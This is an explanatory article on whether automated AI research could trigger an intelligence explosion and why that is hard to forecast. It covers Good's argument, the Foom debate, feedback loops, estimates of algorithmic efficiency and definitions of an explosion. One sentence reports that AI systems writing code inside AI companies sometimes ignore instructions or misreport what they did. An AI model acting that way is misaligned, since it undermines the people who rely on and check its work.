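# Could AI research produce a capabilities explosion, and why is it hard to forecast?

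## How AI progress is made, and where the idea of an explosion comes from

A capabilities explosion is a large acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI itself, in which advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months. Most writers use the older name, "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a qualitative break with the last few years, when progress was rapid but largely steady. The paper's co-authors include people at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable models, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The idea is about sixty years old, but the modern argument depends heavily on how companies now build AI systems, which its early proponents knew nothing about.

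### What goes into a better model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, which a computer adjusts step by step during training until the model predicts its training data well. The number of calculations this takes is called training compute. Developers can increase it by spending more money on chips or by waiting for hardware researchers to make better ones. Compute in the largest training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year from 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), although many of the underlying figures are informal estimates and the uncertainty range for 2022–2024 was 1.5-fold to almost 12-fold a year. More compute can give a model new abilities as well as improve the ones it has. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of two early OpenAI models. GPT-3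 was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2, but it could hold a conversation, translate and write working code, whereas GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text.

The improvement from extra compute follows a regular pattern, which researchers call a scaling law. Developers measure a model's error by, for instance, how badly it predicts the next word of unseen text. When they train a series of ever larger models on ever more data and plot the error against training compute, the points lie close to a smooth curve. The usual formula is error = E + a × C^(−b), where C is the training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the part of the error above the floor by the same fraction, which would be about 11 percent if b were, say, 0.05. Developers can therefore estimate a large model's error before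 they train it, but its abilities are harder to foresee. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that scores on familiar tests often rise predictably, while new capabilities tend to emerge in subtle and surprising ways.

Algorithms are the second input. A better architecture (the model's internal structure) or training procedure achieves the same performance with fewer calculations. The same work cites an estimate that, in early 2025, the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling by a factor of roughly three each year. Researchers multiply the growth in training compute by this efficiency gain to get the growth in "effective compute".

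The amount and the kind of data both matter. Developers began with text from the internet and demonstrations by human experts. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer, they now also have models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed.

Much of this learning takes place in post-training, which follows the main training run. After the main run, a language model only continues text in the style of its training data. Post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, uses tools such as a web browser, and works through problems in steps. Anthropic informally estimated that such enhancements added another threefold gain in efficiency each year, though most of the evidence was recent and the figure is less certain than those for compute and algorithms.

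Finally, running a trained model takes computation, called inference compute. Developers can use more of it to let the model reason for longer before answering a question, or to run more copies of the model at once. Running more copies becomes important once the copies do research.

Forethought groups everything other than the chips under "software", including data and post-training. Software progress comes from a routine that is much the same in every laboratory. A researcher proposes an idea, such as a change to the architecture, and codes it. She trains one small model with the change and another without it, and compares their errors. She then judges whether the difference is real, whether it would survive in a model many times larger, and which idea to test next. Scaling laws help her extrapolate from small models to large ones. The experiments also need chips, so they compete with training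 and with customers for the same machines.

Almost all AI research happens on a computer, and much of it produces a number that shows whether an idea helped. Partly for these reasons, Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work. AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them, but people still have to step in when a system ignores its instructions, misreports what it did or cannot finish the task.

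### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the idea its classic form. He had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, and he expected the first machine of this kind to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which was a good guess. His argument fits into a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
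2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Conclusion: there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in the step from the third line to the conclusion. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, then that machine, being better at design than people, can build something better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on. This process, in which an AI system produces a more capable system that takes over the work of producing the next one, is usually called recursive self-improvement. The term covers both a single program that rewrites its own code and a company whose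 AI systems do the research behind its next model.

Chalmers identified the argument's weak point as the proportionality thesis, his name for the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because more intelligent systems are not better designers, or because returns diminish. For example, if a 10 percent gain in one generation makes possible only a 5 percent gain in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the machines would keep improving forever, but their total gain would never reach 22 percent. Recursive self-improvement can therefore happen without an explosion, a possibility Good did not address when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

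Chalmers argued that the case for an explosion requires some capacity that improves the ability to create systems with more of that same capacity. It does not require a single thing called intelligence, whose existence a sceptic may doubt. He suggested programming ability as a candidate. Other abilities would rise only to the extent that they correlate with the self-amplifying one. Today the natural candidate is skill at AI research, and whether an explosion in that skill would also raise other abilities is a separate question.

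Good's argument gives no timetable, but the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff added one in 1985. If computing speed doubles every two years and human-level AI systems take over computer design, the designers run twice as fast after the first doubling. The next doubling then takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so the infinite series of doublings finishes in four years. Chalmers noted that physics rules out infinite speed. The assumption that speed would keep doubling indefinitely is also optimistic. But Solomonoff also discussed a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers, an idea that has held up better.

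### Sudden and local, or gradual and widespread

Good did not say where an explosion would happen or how abrupt it would be. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself very quickly.) They disagreed about a "local" explosion, which Hanson describes as a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, finding a big innovation in the architecture of its AI system and using it to pull ahead (reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Muehlhauser, 2016).

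Hanson doubted that a small team could do this. He imagined a company, UberTool, that improves a set of tools, uses them to improve the same tools further, and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. His team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. But it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought the team fell short because tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

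Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop lacked something, and put most weight on how quickly a competitor can use its output in its further work and how much earlier wins contribute to later ones. Yudkowsky (2013) later developed the point in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, arguing that people have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in many things, but never in larger brains or faster neurons. An AI system could reinvest in its own hardware and algorithms, so he expected its growth to rise sharply above anything in human history.

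The same paper compares the problem with a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Yudkowsky described three cases for AI. In the "fizzle", each improvement yields too little to lead to the next. In the "combustion", k is slightly above 1 and AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, a view he attributed to Hanson, who had not confirmed it. In the "explosion", k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly.

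The speed of each round of improvement matters as much as its size. In the first man-made reactor, in Chicago in 1942, the neutron multiplication factor, k, was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged with a delay. With the same k and no delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky's reactor example explains why later writers pay so much attention to how long each round of improvement takes, though it is not evidence about AI and he did not offer it as such.

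Hanson also thought change could be fast. Yudkowsky cites an earlier prediction by Hanson that the world economy's doubling time could fall to between a month and a year. The two disagreed about whether one project could outrun everyone else and how much warning there would be. They drew their evidence from history and human evolution, and Yudkowsky ended by calling for explicit return-on-investment curves, which nobody had yet drawn up for AI.

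### A workforce of copies

More recent versions of the argument start from a large company that has trained a model able to do the work of its research staff, rather than from a small team with a brilliant insight. Training is expensive but happens once, and the company can then run as many copies of the model as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's present chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if AI systems reach expert level and cost about as much to run as current ones. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers today. The copies would look for software improvements, which would make the next model more capable or cheaper to run, and the same chips would then support a larger and better workforce.

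To judge how much difference so many extra researchers would make, Chan and colleagues consider the opposite case. If today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower, progress would probably slow dramatically. This suggests that adding researchers would make a large difference, but it does not settle the matter, since losing nine in ten researchers may slow progress far more than adding the same number would speed it up.

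This version requires a less capable machine than Good's did. Forethought sets the threshold at systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, which is well short of surpassing every human at everything. The systems would make up the difference by running quickly and in large numbers. This also weakens part of Hanson's objection, because millions of copies inside one company might produce the thousands of small insights that Engelbart's team lacked, though they would not replace the outside users from whom many such insights come.

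### Three feedback loops

AI could contribute to its own improvement through hardware as well as software. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, data and training methods while the chips stay the same. In the chip technology loop, they design better chips. In the chip production loop, they help make more chips, which eventually requires building more factories.

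Forethought distinguishes three kinds of explosion by the feedback loops they require. A software explosion needs only the software loop. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chip designs, and a full-stack explosion needs greater chip production as well. If the software loop is too weak on its own, an explosion could therefore still happen, but the acceleration would have to wait for hardware.

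A new chip design has no effect until a factory has made the chips and someone has installed them, and a new factory takes years to build. A software improvement works on chips that are already running, and a company can use a better model for the next round of research almost as soon as it has one. Forethought therefore expects the software loop to have the shortest delays and to be the first that AI systems take over entirely. It expects chip production to have the longest delays and to be taken over last. The software loop still has delays, since training a leading model can take three months or more.

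This kind of feedback is not new. Engineers have long used better computers to design better computers, and no explosion followed. But people did most of the work, and their number and speed barely changed from one round to the next. If AI systems did all of the research, the workforce would grow with every improvement it made, while further improvements would presumably become harder to find. It is unclear which effect would be stronger, or whether anyone could tell in advance.

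## Measuring progress by the compute needed for a fixed accuracy

Judging whether AI progress is speeding up requires a measure of progress, and raw test scores are a poor one. A rise in accuracy from 94.99 to 99.99 percent is far more impressive than a rise from 89 to 94 percent, although both are five points. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) therefore holds accuracy constant and measures how much training compute it takes to reach it. Computer scientists have long judged sorting methods in much the same way, by how much computation they need to get the right answer.

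The measure needs a reference year and a fixed accuracy. Algorithmic efficiency, A, is the training compute that the reference year's best algorithms need to reach that accuracy, divided by the training compute that a later year's best algorithms need. In the reference year A is 1. If a developer then trains a model with an amount of compute C, the effective compute of that run is

E = A × C

From here on, E stands for effective compute, the amount of compute that the older algorithms would have needed to produce an equally good model. (In the scaling law described earlier, E stood for the minimum error.)

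Suppose reaching a certain accuracy took 8 × 10^22 FLOP (arithmetic operations) in one year and 10^22 FLOP two years later. Then A rose 8-fold, or about 2.8-fold a year, since 2.8 × 2.8 is roughly 8. If the largest training run also grew 20-fold in those two years, effective compute rose 8 × 20 = 160-fold. Someone still using the old algorithms would have needed a run 160 times as large as the old record to match the new one.

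The comparison is hypothetical, because nobody trains enormous models with outdated methods. In a survey of forecasters, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, imagines a team that has the old algorithms, the extra compute and about three months to adapt the algorithms to the larger scale. Without those three months, the old methods could fail for a trivial reason, such as a badly chosen setting, and A would come out too high.

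Multiplying A by C also assumes that a better algorithm changes the error in the scaling law from floor + a × C^(−b) to floor + a × (A × C)^(−b), with the same floor and the same exponent b. On a graph of error against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, the whole curve then moves left by the same distance, so A is the same whichever accuracy one picks. If an innovation changes b or the floor, A depends on the accuracy chosen, and no single number describes a given year's algorithmic efficiency.

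### Image classification and text prediction

Hernandez and Brown used the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, as their fixed target. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the correct label was among AlexNet's five top-ranked labels 79.1 percent of the time. They trained later open-source models until each matched that figure. They calculated each model's training compute by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and by the number of passes needed. Between 2012 and 2019 the compute needed fell 44-fold, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

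EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient model in the comparison, used less compute than AlexNet because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the data and half as many FLOP per pass.

The figure of 44 depends partly on how the models were trained and compared. AlexNet reached 78.8 percent after 62 of its 90 passes. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain. They also smoothed the schedule by which the newer models' learning slows during training, which hardly affected the final accuracy but often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a paper from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, makes the more general criticism that the result is sensitive to the exact benchmark and threshold. Epoch's own estimate for computer vision, which it uses in its *Direct Approach interactive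 model*, is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5-fold, with an 80 percent interval from roughly 1.8-fold to 6-fold. Hernandez and Brown's result works out at about 1.7-fold a year.

This measure counts FLOP rather than dollars because falling dollar costs reflect several kinds of progress. In a public contest to train an image classifier to a somewhat higher accuracy, the winning cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Better algorithms explain part of that drop, but cheaper chips, cheaper cloud services and better use of the hardware also contributed.

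For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) replaced retraining with statistics. The paper used published results from hundreds of models dating from 2012 to 2023 and took as its measure of performance the error in predicting text. It started from a scaling law with separate terms for the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers in the model) and the amount of training data D, and let both count for more with every year that passed:

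error = floor + p × N^(−α) × e^(−α′t) + q × D^(−β) × e^(−β′t)

Here t is the number of years since the start, and p, q, α and β are the ordinary constants of the scaling law. The new constants α′ and β′ represent algorithmic progress. If they are above zero, a model with the same N and D has a lower error in a later year. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so more efficient use of parameters and of data combine to reduce the compute needed to reach a given error.

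In the fit, the compute needed for a given error fell about threefold a year, or some 22,000-fold over the whole period. With later data, the 95 percent interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post by one of the paper's co-authors, also notes that the equation assumes all developers have equally good algorithms at any one time, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. The co-author called this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

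The equation also keeps the exponents α and β constant over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested versions in which they could change, but they changed very little, and a model that allowed only this kind of progress predicted held-out data about as badly as a model with no progress. The paper concluded that changes in the exponents were negligible, but later experiments produced very different results.

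### From one accuracy to a capability index

A fixed accuracy soon stops being useful for measuring progress because new models exceed it. According to Hernandez and Brown, computers took 15 years to reach human-level performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, seven years on ImageNet, and nine months on GLUE, a set of language tasks. A harder benchmark cannot be used to compare older models, since they all score close to zero on it. Developers also rarely test every model on the same benchmarks.

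Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model gets a capability K, each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope s, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (K − D)))

The formula describes an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model scores 73 percent if its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 27 percent if it is one unit below. Psychologists use similar formulas to estimate the ability of people who have answered different exam questions.

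A computer then searches for the values of K, D and s that best fit the observed scores. The data consisted of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with at least four benchmarks per model. An old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common, but they can still be placed on the same scale through a chain of models between them, each sharing some benchmarks with its neighbours.

The formula depends only on the difference between K and D, so adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would fit the data equally well. So would stretching the whole scale and shrinking the slopes to match. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and its GPT-5 of 2025 has 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with continuously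 updated data and numbers rescaled to be easier to read.

The fit does not use the models' dates or training compute, so it is fair to compare the index with either. But the index reduces each model to one number. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their index predicted and worse on a benchmark involving images, while some of Google's models showed the opposite pattern. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. For example, splitting a benchmark into two equally difficult halves would double its weight without changing the questions.

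To get from the index back to A, one needs to know how much capability extra compute buys when the algorithms stay the same. Ho and colleagues used the relation

K = k × ln(C) + q

where k is the return to compute and q is the quality of the algorithms and data. If q rises by Δq, a developer can reach the old capability with e^(Δq/k) times less compute. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, made by Meta, because the models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models q rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given capability was falling sixfold each year.

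The yearly gain depends on k, which is estimated from twelve models. The Llama 2 family has a k of 0.20, which implies a fourfold yearly gain, while the Llama 3.1 family has a k of 0.12, which implies a twentyfold gain. Across the families, the confidence intervals range from no improvement to a 50-fold gain a year. Ho and colleagues somewhat distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

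### Catching up and moving ahead

The sixfold figure concerns progress at the frontier, meaning the gains that better algorithms bring to the best models available. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), separates this from catch-up progress, meaning how quickly others can reproduce, with less compute, what a leading model has already done.

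Catch-up progress is easier to measure because it involves no hypotheticals. MIRI took capability scores from the firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks, and compute estimates from Epoch AI. For each of several score levels, it recorded every model from 2023–2025 that had reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model had, then fitted a line to those records. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and almost 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines.

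The individual lines vary enormously. The compute needed fell about 9-fold a year for a score of 20 or more, and 30,000-fold for a score of 45 or more. The second figure is so large partly because xAI's Grok 3, the first model in the data to pass 45, used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later and, by Epoch's estimate, had used much less. Algorithms didn't improve by an order of magnitude in that week. In the discussion under *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, one commenter argued that such compute-heavy models drove the whole result. MIRI's author reran the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model and got 44-fold for the average and still 16-fold for the median, and the commenter withdrew the claim. For one particular score level, the two then made similar predictions for the next year, with the author expecting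 a 20-fold fall and the commenter a 13-fold fall. MIRI settled on an overall expectation of 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Catch-up may be faster than frontier progress for reasons that would not help a leading developer. The most important is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3 percent of the training compute. By the usual accounting this is a gain of more than thirtyfold, but that figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not have been made. A company whose largest training run is 10^25 FLOP cannot distil its own models to get more out of its next run of the same size.

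An explosion would require progress at the frontier, so the catch-up figures probably overstate the relevant rate of progress. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, but companies often do not disclose which models are. Including the known distilled models changed their estimate only from about sixfold to fivefold, which is some evidence that undisclosed distillation does not distort it much.

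### Gains that appear only at large scale

All of these estimates treat the gain as a single multiplier. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of a 22,000-fold gain. They replaced components of a small modern language model with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together they made training 7.9 times more efficient than with the best pre-2017 design, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the individual gains, because the improvements partly overlap. Adding estimates from the literature for untested improvements, including better data, brought the total to about 76-fold. This initial total left a factor of 290 unexplained.

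They then repeated the comparison at different scales. The old design was the LSTM, a network that processes text one word at a time, and the new one was the Transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the basis of nearly all language models. As training compute C grew, the error above the floor fell as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and as C^(−0.093) for the Transformer, so the gap between them widened. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a high error and 29 times at a lower one.

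Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical figure for notable models in 2023, and estimated that the move from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the compute needed 352-fold. Chinchilla scaling, which divides compute more evenly between larger models and more data, contributed a further 3.7-fold reduction, which also grows with scale. All other changes contributed 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Better data might explain the remaining 6.5-fold gap to 22,000.

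If this is right, much of the progress that earlier work attributed to a steady flow of new ideas came from the growth of compute, which made a few old ideas more valuable every year. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which only part of the network processes each word. The algorithmic efficiency of these same models grows by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two when measured against ordinary Transformers.

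The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the curves have to be extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude of compute, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the exponents 25 percent larger or smaller while holding the error at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. They also found little earlier work on how to train large LSTMs well, so better training settings could narrow the gap.

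*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) claims it has been conclusively shown that progress has favoured large scales and that a simple product of algorithms and training compute is the wrong model. It considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise capabilities only up to a limit set by the available training compute. Automated researchers could then greatly improve algorithms but see little benefit until the developer had more chips. The measurements so far support the weaker conclusion that a historical estimate of A probably overstates what the same research would have achieved with a fixed stock of chips.

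Epoch AI's newsletter, however, attributes much of the efficiency gain to better data, as developers moved from raw web text to filtered and often machine-written material aimed at the tasks they care about. Its author's best guess, covering all kinds of training, is that efficiency improves tenfold each year. At that rate, it would have risen about a millionfold in the almost six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, and the two designs do not look different enough to explain that. The newsletter adds that capabilities have lately improved without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain more easily than an advantage that appears only at scale.

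| Source | What stays fixed | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 1.6–1.7, depending on when AlexNet's training stops |
| Epoch AI | Computer-vision performance | 2.5-fold | 1.8–6 (80%) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Text-prediction error, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5–64 (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text-prediction error, reconstructed from individual innovations | 2.1-fold | 1.8–2.6 (exponent gap ±25%, anchored at 10^16 FLOP) |
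| Ho and colleagues | Capability index, leading models | 6-fold | 1–50 (across model families) |
| MIRI | Intelligence Index score, catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2–200 (80%, around an overall guess of 20) |
| Epoch AI | Capability, all training (author's guess) | 10-fold | 2–50 (80%) |

The rows measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. Several independent methods give estimates of a few-fold gain or more per year for language models, but none can reliably distinguish a threefold gain from a tenfold one.

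### Cases that strain the measure

**A result that the old algorithms could never match.** An old method's error might fall towards a floor of 10 percent, with every hundredfold increase in compute cutting the part above the floor by a factor of ten. Reaching 11 percent would then take 100 times as much compute as reaching 20 percent, and reaching 10.1 percent would take 10,000 times as much. No amount of compute would get it to 9 percent. If a new method reaches all of these errors with little compute, A is moderate at 20 percent, very large at 10.1 percent and undefined (or infinite) at 9 percent, where the formula E = A × C gives no usable answer. Researchers can instead compare the methods at an accuracy both reach, but this leaves out the lower errors that made the new method valuable. Hernandez and Brown thought that new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the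 efficiency gains they could observe.

Researchers rarely know whether an old method has stopped improving with more compute or is still improving very slowly, because finding out would require an enormous training run with obsolete algorithms. A very high estimate of A may therefore mean that the old method had nearly stopped improving, and readers shouldn't treat it as a precise multiplier.

**Reasoning models.** In 2024, companies began to release models that learn in post-training to reason at length. This improves their answers to hard questions but need not reduce their error in predicting ordinary text. An estimate of A from text-prediction error can therefore miss the advance completely, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* excludes post-training by design. On science and mathematics benchmarks, an Epoch AI analysis cited by Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the early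 reasoning models' gain was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute. METR avoided text prediction because it can miss such gains. It instead defined equal performance by the judgment of a hypothetical panel of experts, who would use benchmarks and other tests to compare the models' economic value.

Estimates based on benchmarks may err in the opposite direction, since they usually leave out the extra inference compute. A commenter on MIRI's post noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on the Intelligence Index with reasoning on and 41 with it off. An estimate that uses the higher score credits the whole difference to training efficiency, although part of it comes from the extra compute used for each answer. MIRI used the highest reasoning setting because it considered running costs usually small compared with what a determined user can afford. That is reasonable for someone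 worried about misuse, but less so for a company that wants to run millions of copies.

If a developer halves the inference compute per answer without changing the training compute or the quality of the answers, neither A nor effective compute changes, but the same chips can now run twice as many automated researchers. Hernandez and Brown chose to measure training efficiency because they cared more about which systems could be built than about how much compute it took to run them. Because inference efficiency affects how large an AI workforce can be, it needs a separate measure.

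The two can even move in opposite directions. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute, so A rose at least tenfold. But the newer model costs more to use because it writes much longer answers at a similar price per word. Prices offer a rough check on the overall trend in running costs. A separate 2025 study led by Gundlach, which MIRI cites, found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributed about a threefold annual fall to algorithms.

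A benchmark is saturated once the best models score close to 100 percent, and it can't be used to measure further improvement in those models. The compute needed for, say, 90 percent can still fall as smaller models catch up, so A will keep rising on that basis whether or not the frontier is moving. Small errors swamp any estimate of capability based on the remaining differences between the top scores. OpenAI's o1 and o3 have capabilities of 2.28 and 2.51 in the Rosetta Stone fit, and the formula predicts WinoGrande scores for them that are less than two points apart, a gap that a few errors in the answer key can hide entirely. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty halfway between the two models, the predicted gap would be almost six points.

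Saturation affects a capability index less than a single benchmark, because harder tests can still distinguish between models that get nearly everything right on the easy ones, provided someone writes those harder tests in time. The newest benchmarks have the opposite problem. Nearly every model fails them, which leaves only the flat lower end of the S-curve to fit. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks, so a model that suddenly did well on one could at first get a capability score that is too high.

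## What speed-up would count as an explosion

AI progress was fast for years before AI systems contributed much to AI research, so an explosion has to mean progress faster than some earlier rate. Writers differ on which earlier rate to use, how large the speed-up must be, how long it must last and whether its cause matters. The same event can therefore meet one definition of an explosion and fall well short of another.

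### Six years of progress in two

The most exact definition comes from a survey METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025. Participants gave the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. METR calls this a threefold acceleration, because a year's progress at the earlier rate would take four months.

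Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute grew tenfold a year for the six years from 2018 to 2024, or a millionfold in total. To grow a millionfold in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year. That is three tenfold steps a year instead of one, so the line on a logarithmic graph would be three times as steep. "Threefold acceleration" here therefore means thousandfold growth a year, not thirtyfold, which would be only about one and a half times the old rate.

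If effective compute used to grow by a factor of g each year, an m-fold speed-up means it grows by a factor of g^m each year. The threshold therefore depends heavily on estimates of past growth. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, g is 13.5 and a threefold speed-up means growth of about 2,500-fold a year. If efficiency instead grew sixfold a year, g is 27 and the same speed-up means almost 20,000-fold a year.

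The definition combines compute and algorithms, so algorithmic progress may have to speed up by much more than a factor of three. Suppose the old tenfold yearly growth came from a fourfold increase in training compute and a 2.5-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, efficiency must rise 250-fold a year to reach the thousandfold total. That is about six times the old rate of algorithmic progress, because 2.5^6 is roughly 250.

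METR chose a high threshold because even the present rate of progress requires a pace of investment that may be unsustainable. A tripling of that rate might therefore indicate that AI was transforming the productivity of research.

The definition allows three months for adapting old algorithms and relies on a hypothetical expert panel, so it doesn't depend on any single benchmark, but this also makes it hard to apply. Someone would have to judge how much compute the methods of early 2018 would have needed to match a model from early 2024, and nobody has run an experiment like that. METR saw signs that some participants understood the concepts differently.

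METR also describes the threefold rate as repeating the progress from before ChatGPT to GPT-5 every year. That progress happened between 2022 and 2025, when the rate may have been faster than in 2018–2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) presents strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. If the recent rate were already 1.5 times the 2018–2024 rate, doubling it would meet METR's definition, while tripling it would mean 4.5 times the 2018–2024 rate.

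### Looser and stricter definitions

Chan and colleagues define an explosion as years of advances in months or less, which covers a wide range of speeds. Two years of progress in eleven months is just over twice today's pace, while three years in three months is twelve times. In their worked example, the pace rises tenfold, so a year's progress at today's pace takes about five weeks, which suggests they have the faster end of the range in mind. In a note, they leave a precise test to future work.

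METR compares future progress with past progress, but Chan and colleagues compare it with what would have happened without the AI-driven acceleration. If investment dried up, for example, progress might fall to a third of its old rate without automated researchers but stay at the old rate with them. AI would then have tripled the pace of progress, even though progress was no faster than before. Chan and colleagues also describe an explosion as a break with the steady progress of recent years, so they would presumably not count this case as an explosion.

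Anthropic needs a definition because its voluntary safety framework links safeguards to what its models can do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 2026, gives two ways of reaching the threshold for automated AI research. One is for the company's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", in which AI makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in two. The policy gives the example of a threefold increase in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency, which together make ninefold growth a year. Fitting two years of that growth into one would mean about 81-fold growth a year (9 × 9).

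Anthropic attaches several conditions to the doubling:

- The new rate must be double both the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three model generations.
- Automation must be a plausible explanation for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
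- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

Anthropic may also count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed.

The two ways of reaching the threshold may not happen together. Models could replace every researcher at several times the cost and speed up research very little. They could also speed it up greatly while people still do part of the work. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report partly for overlooking this second possibility.

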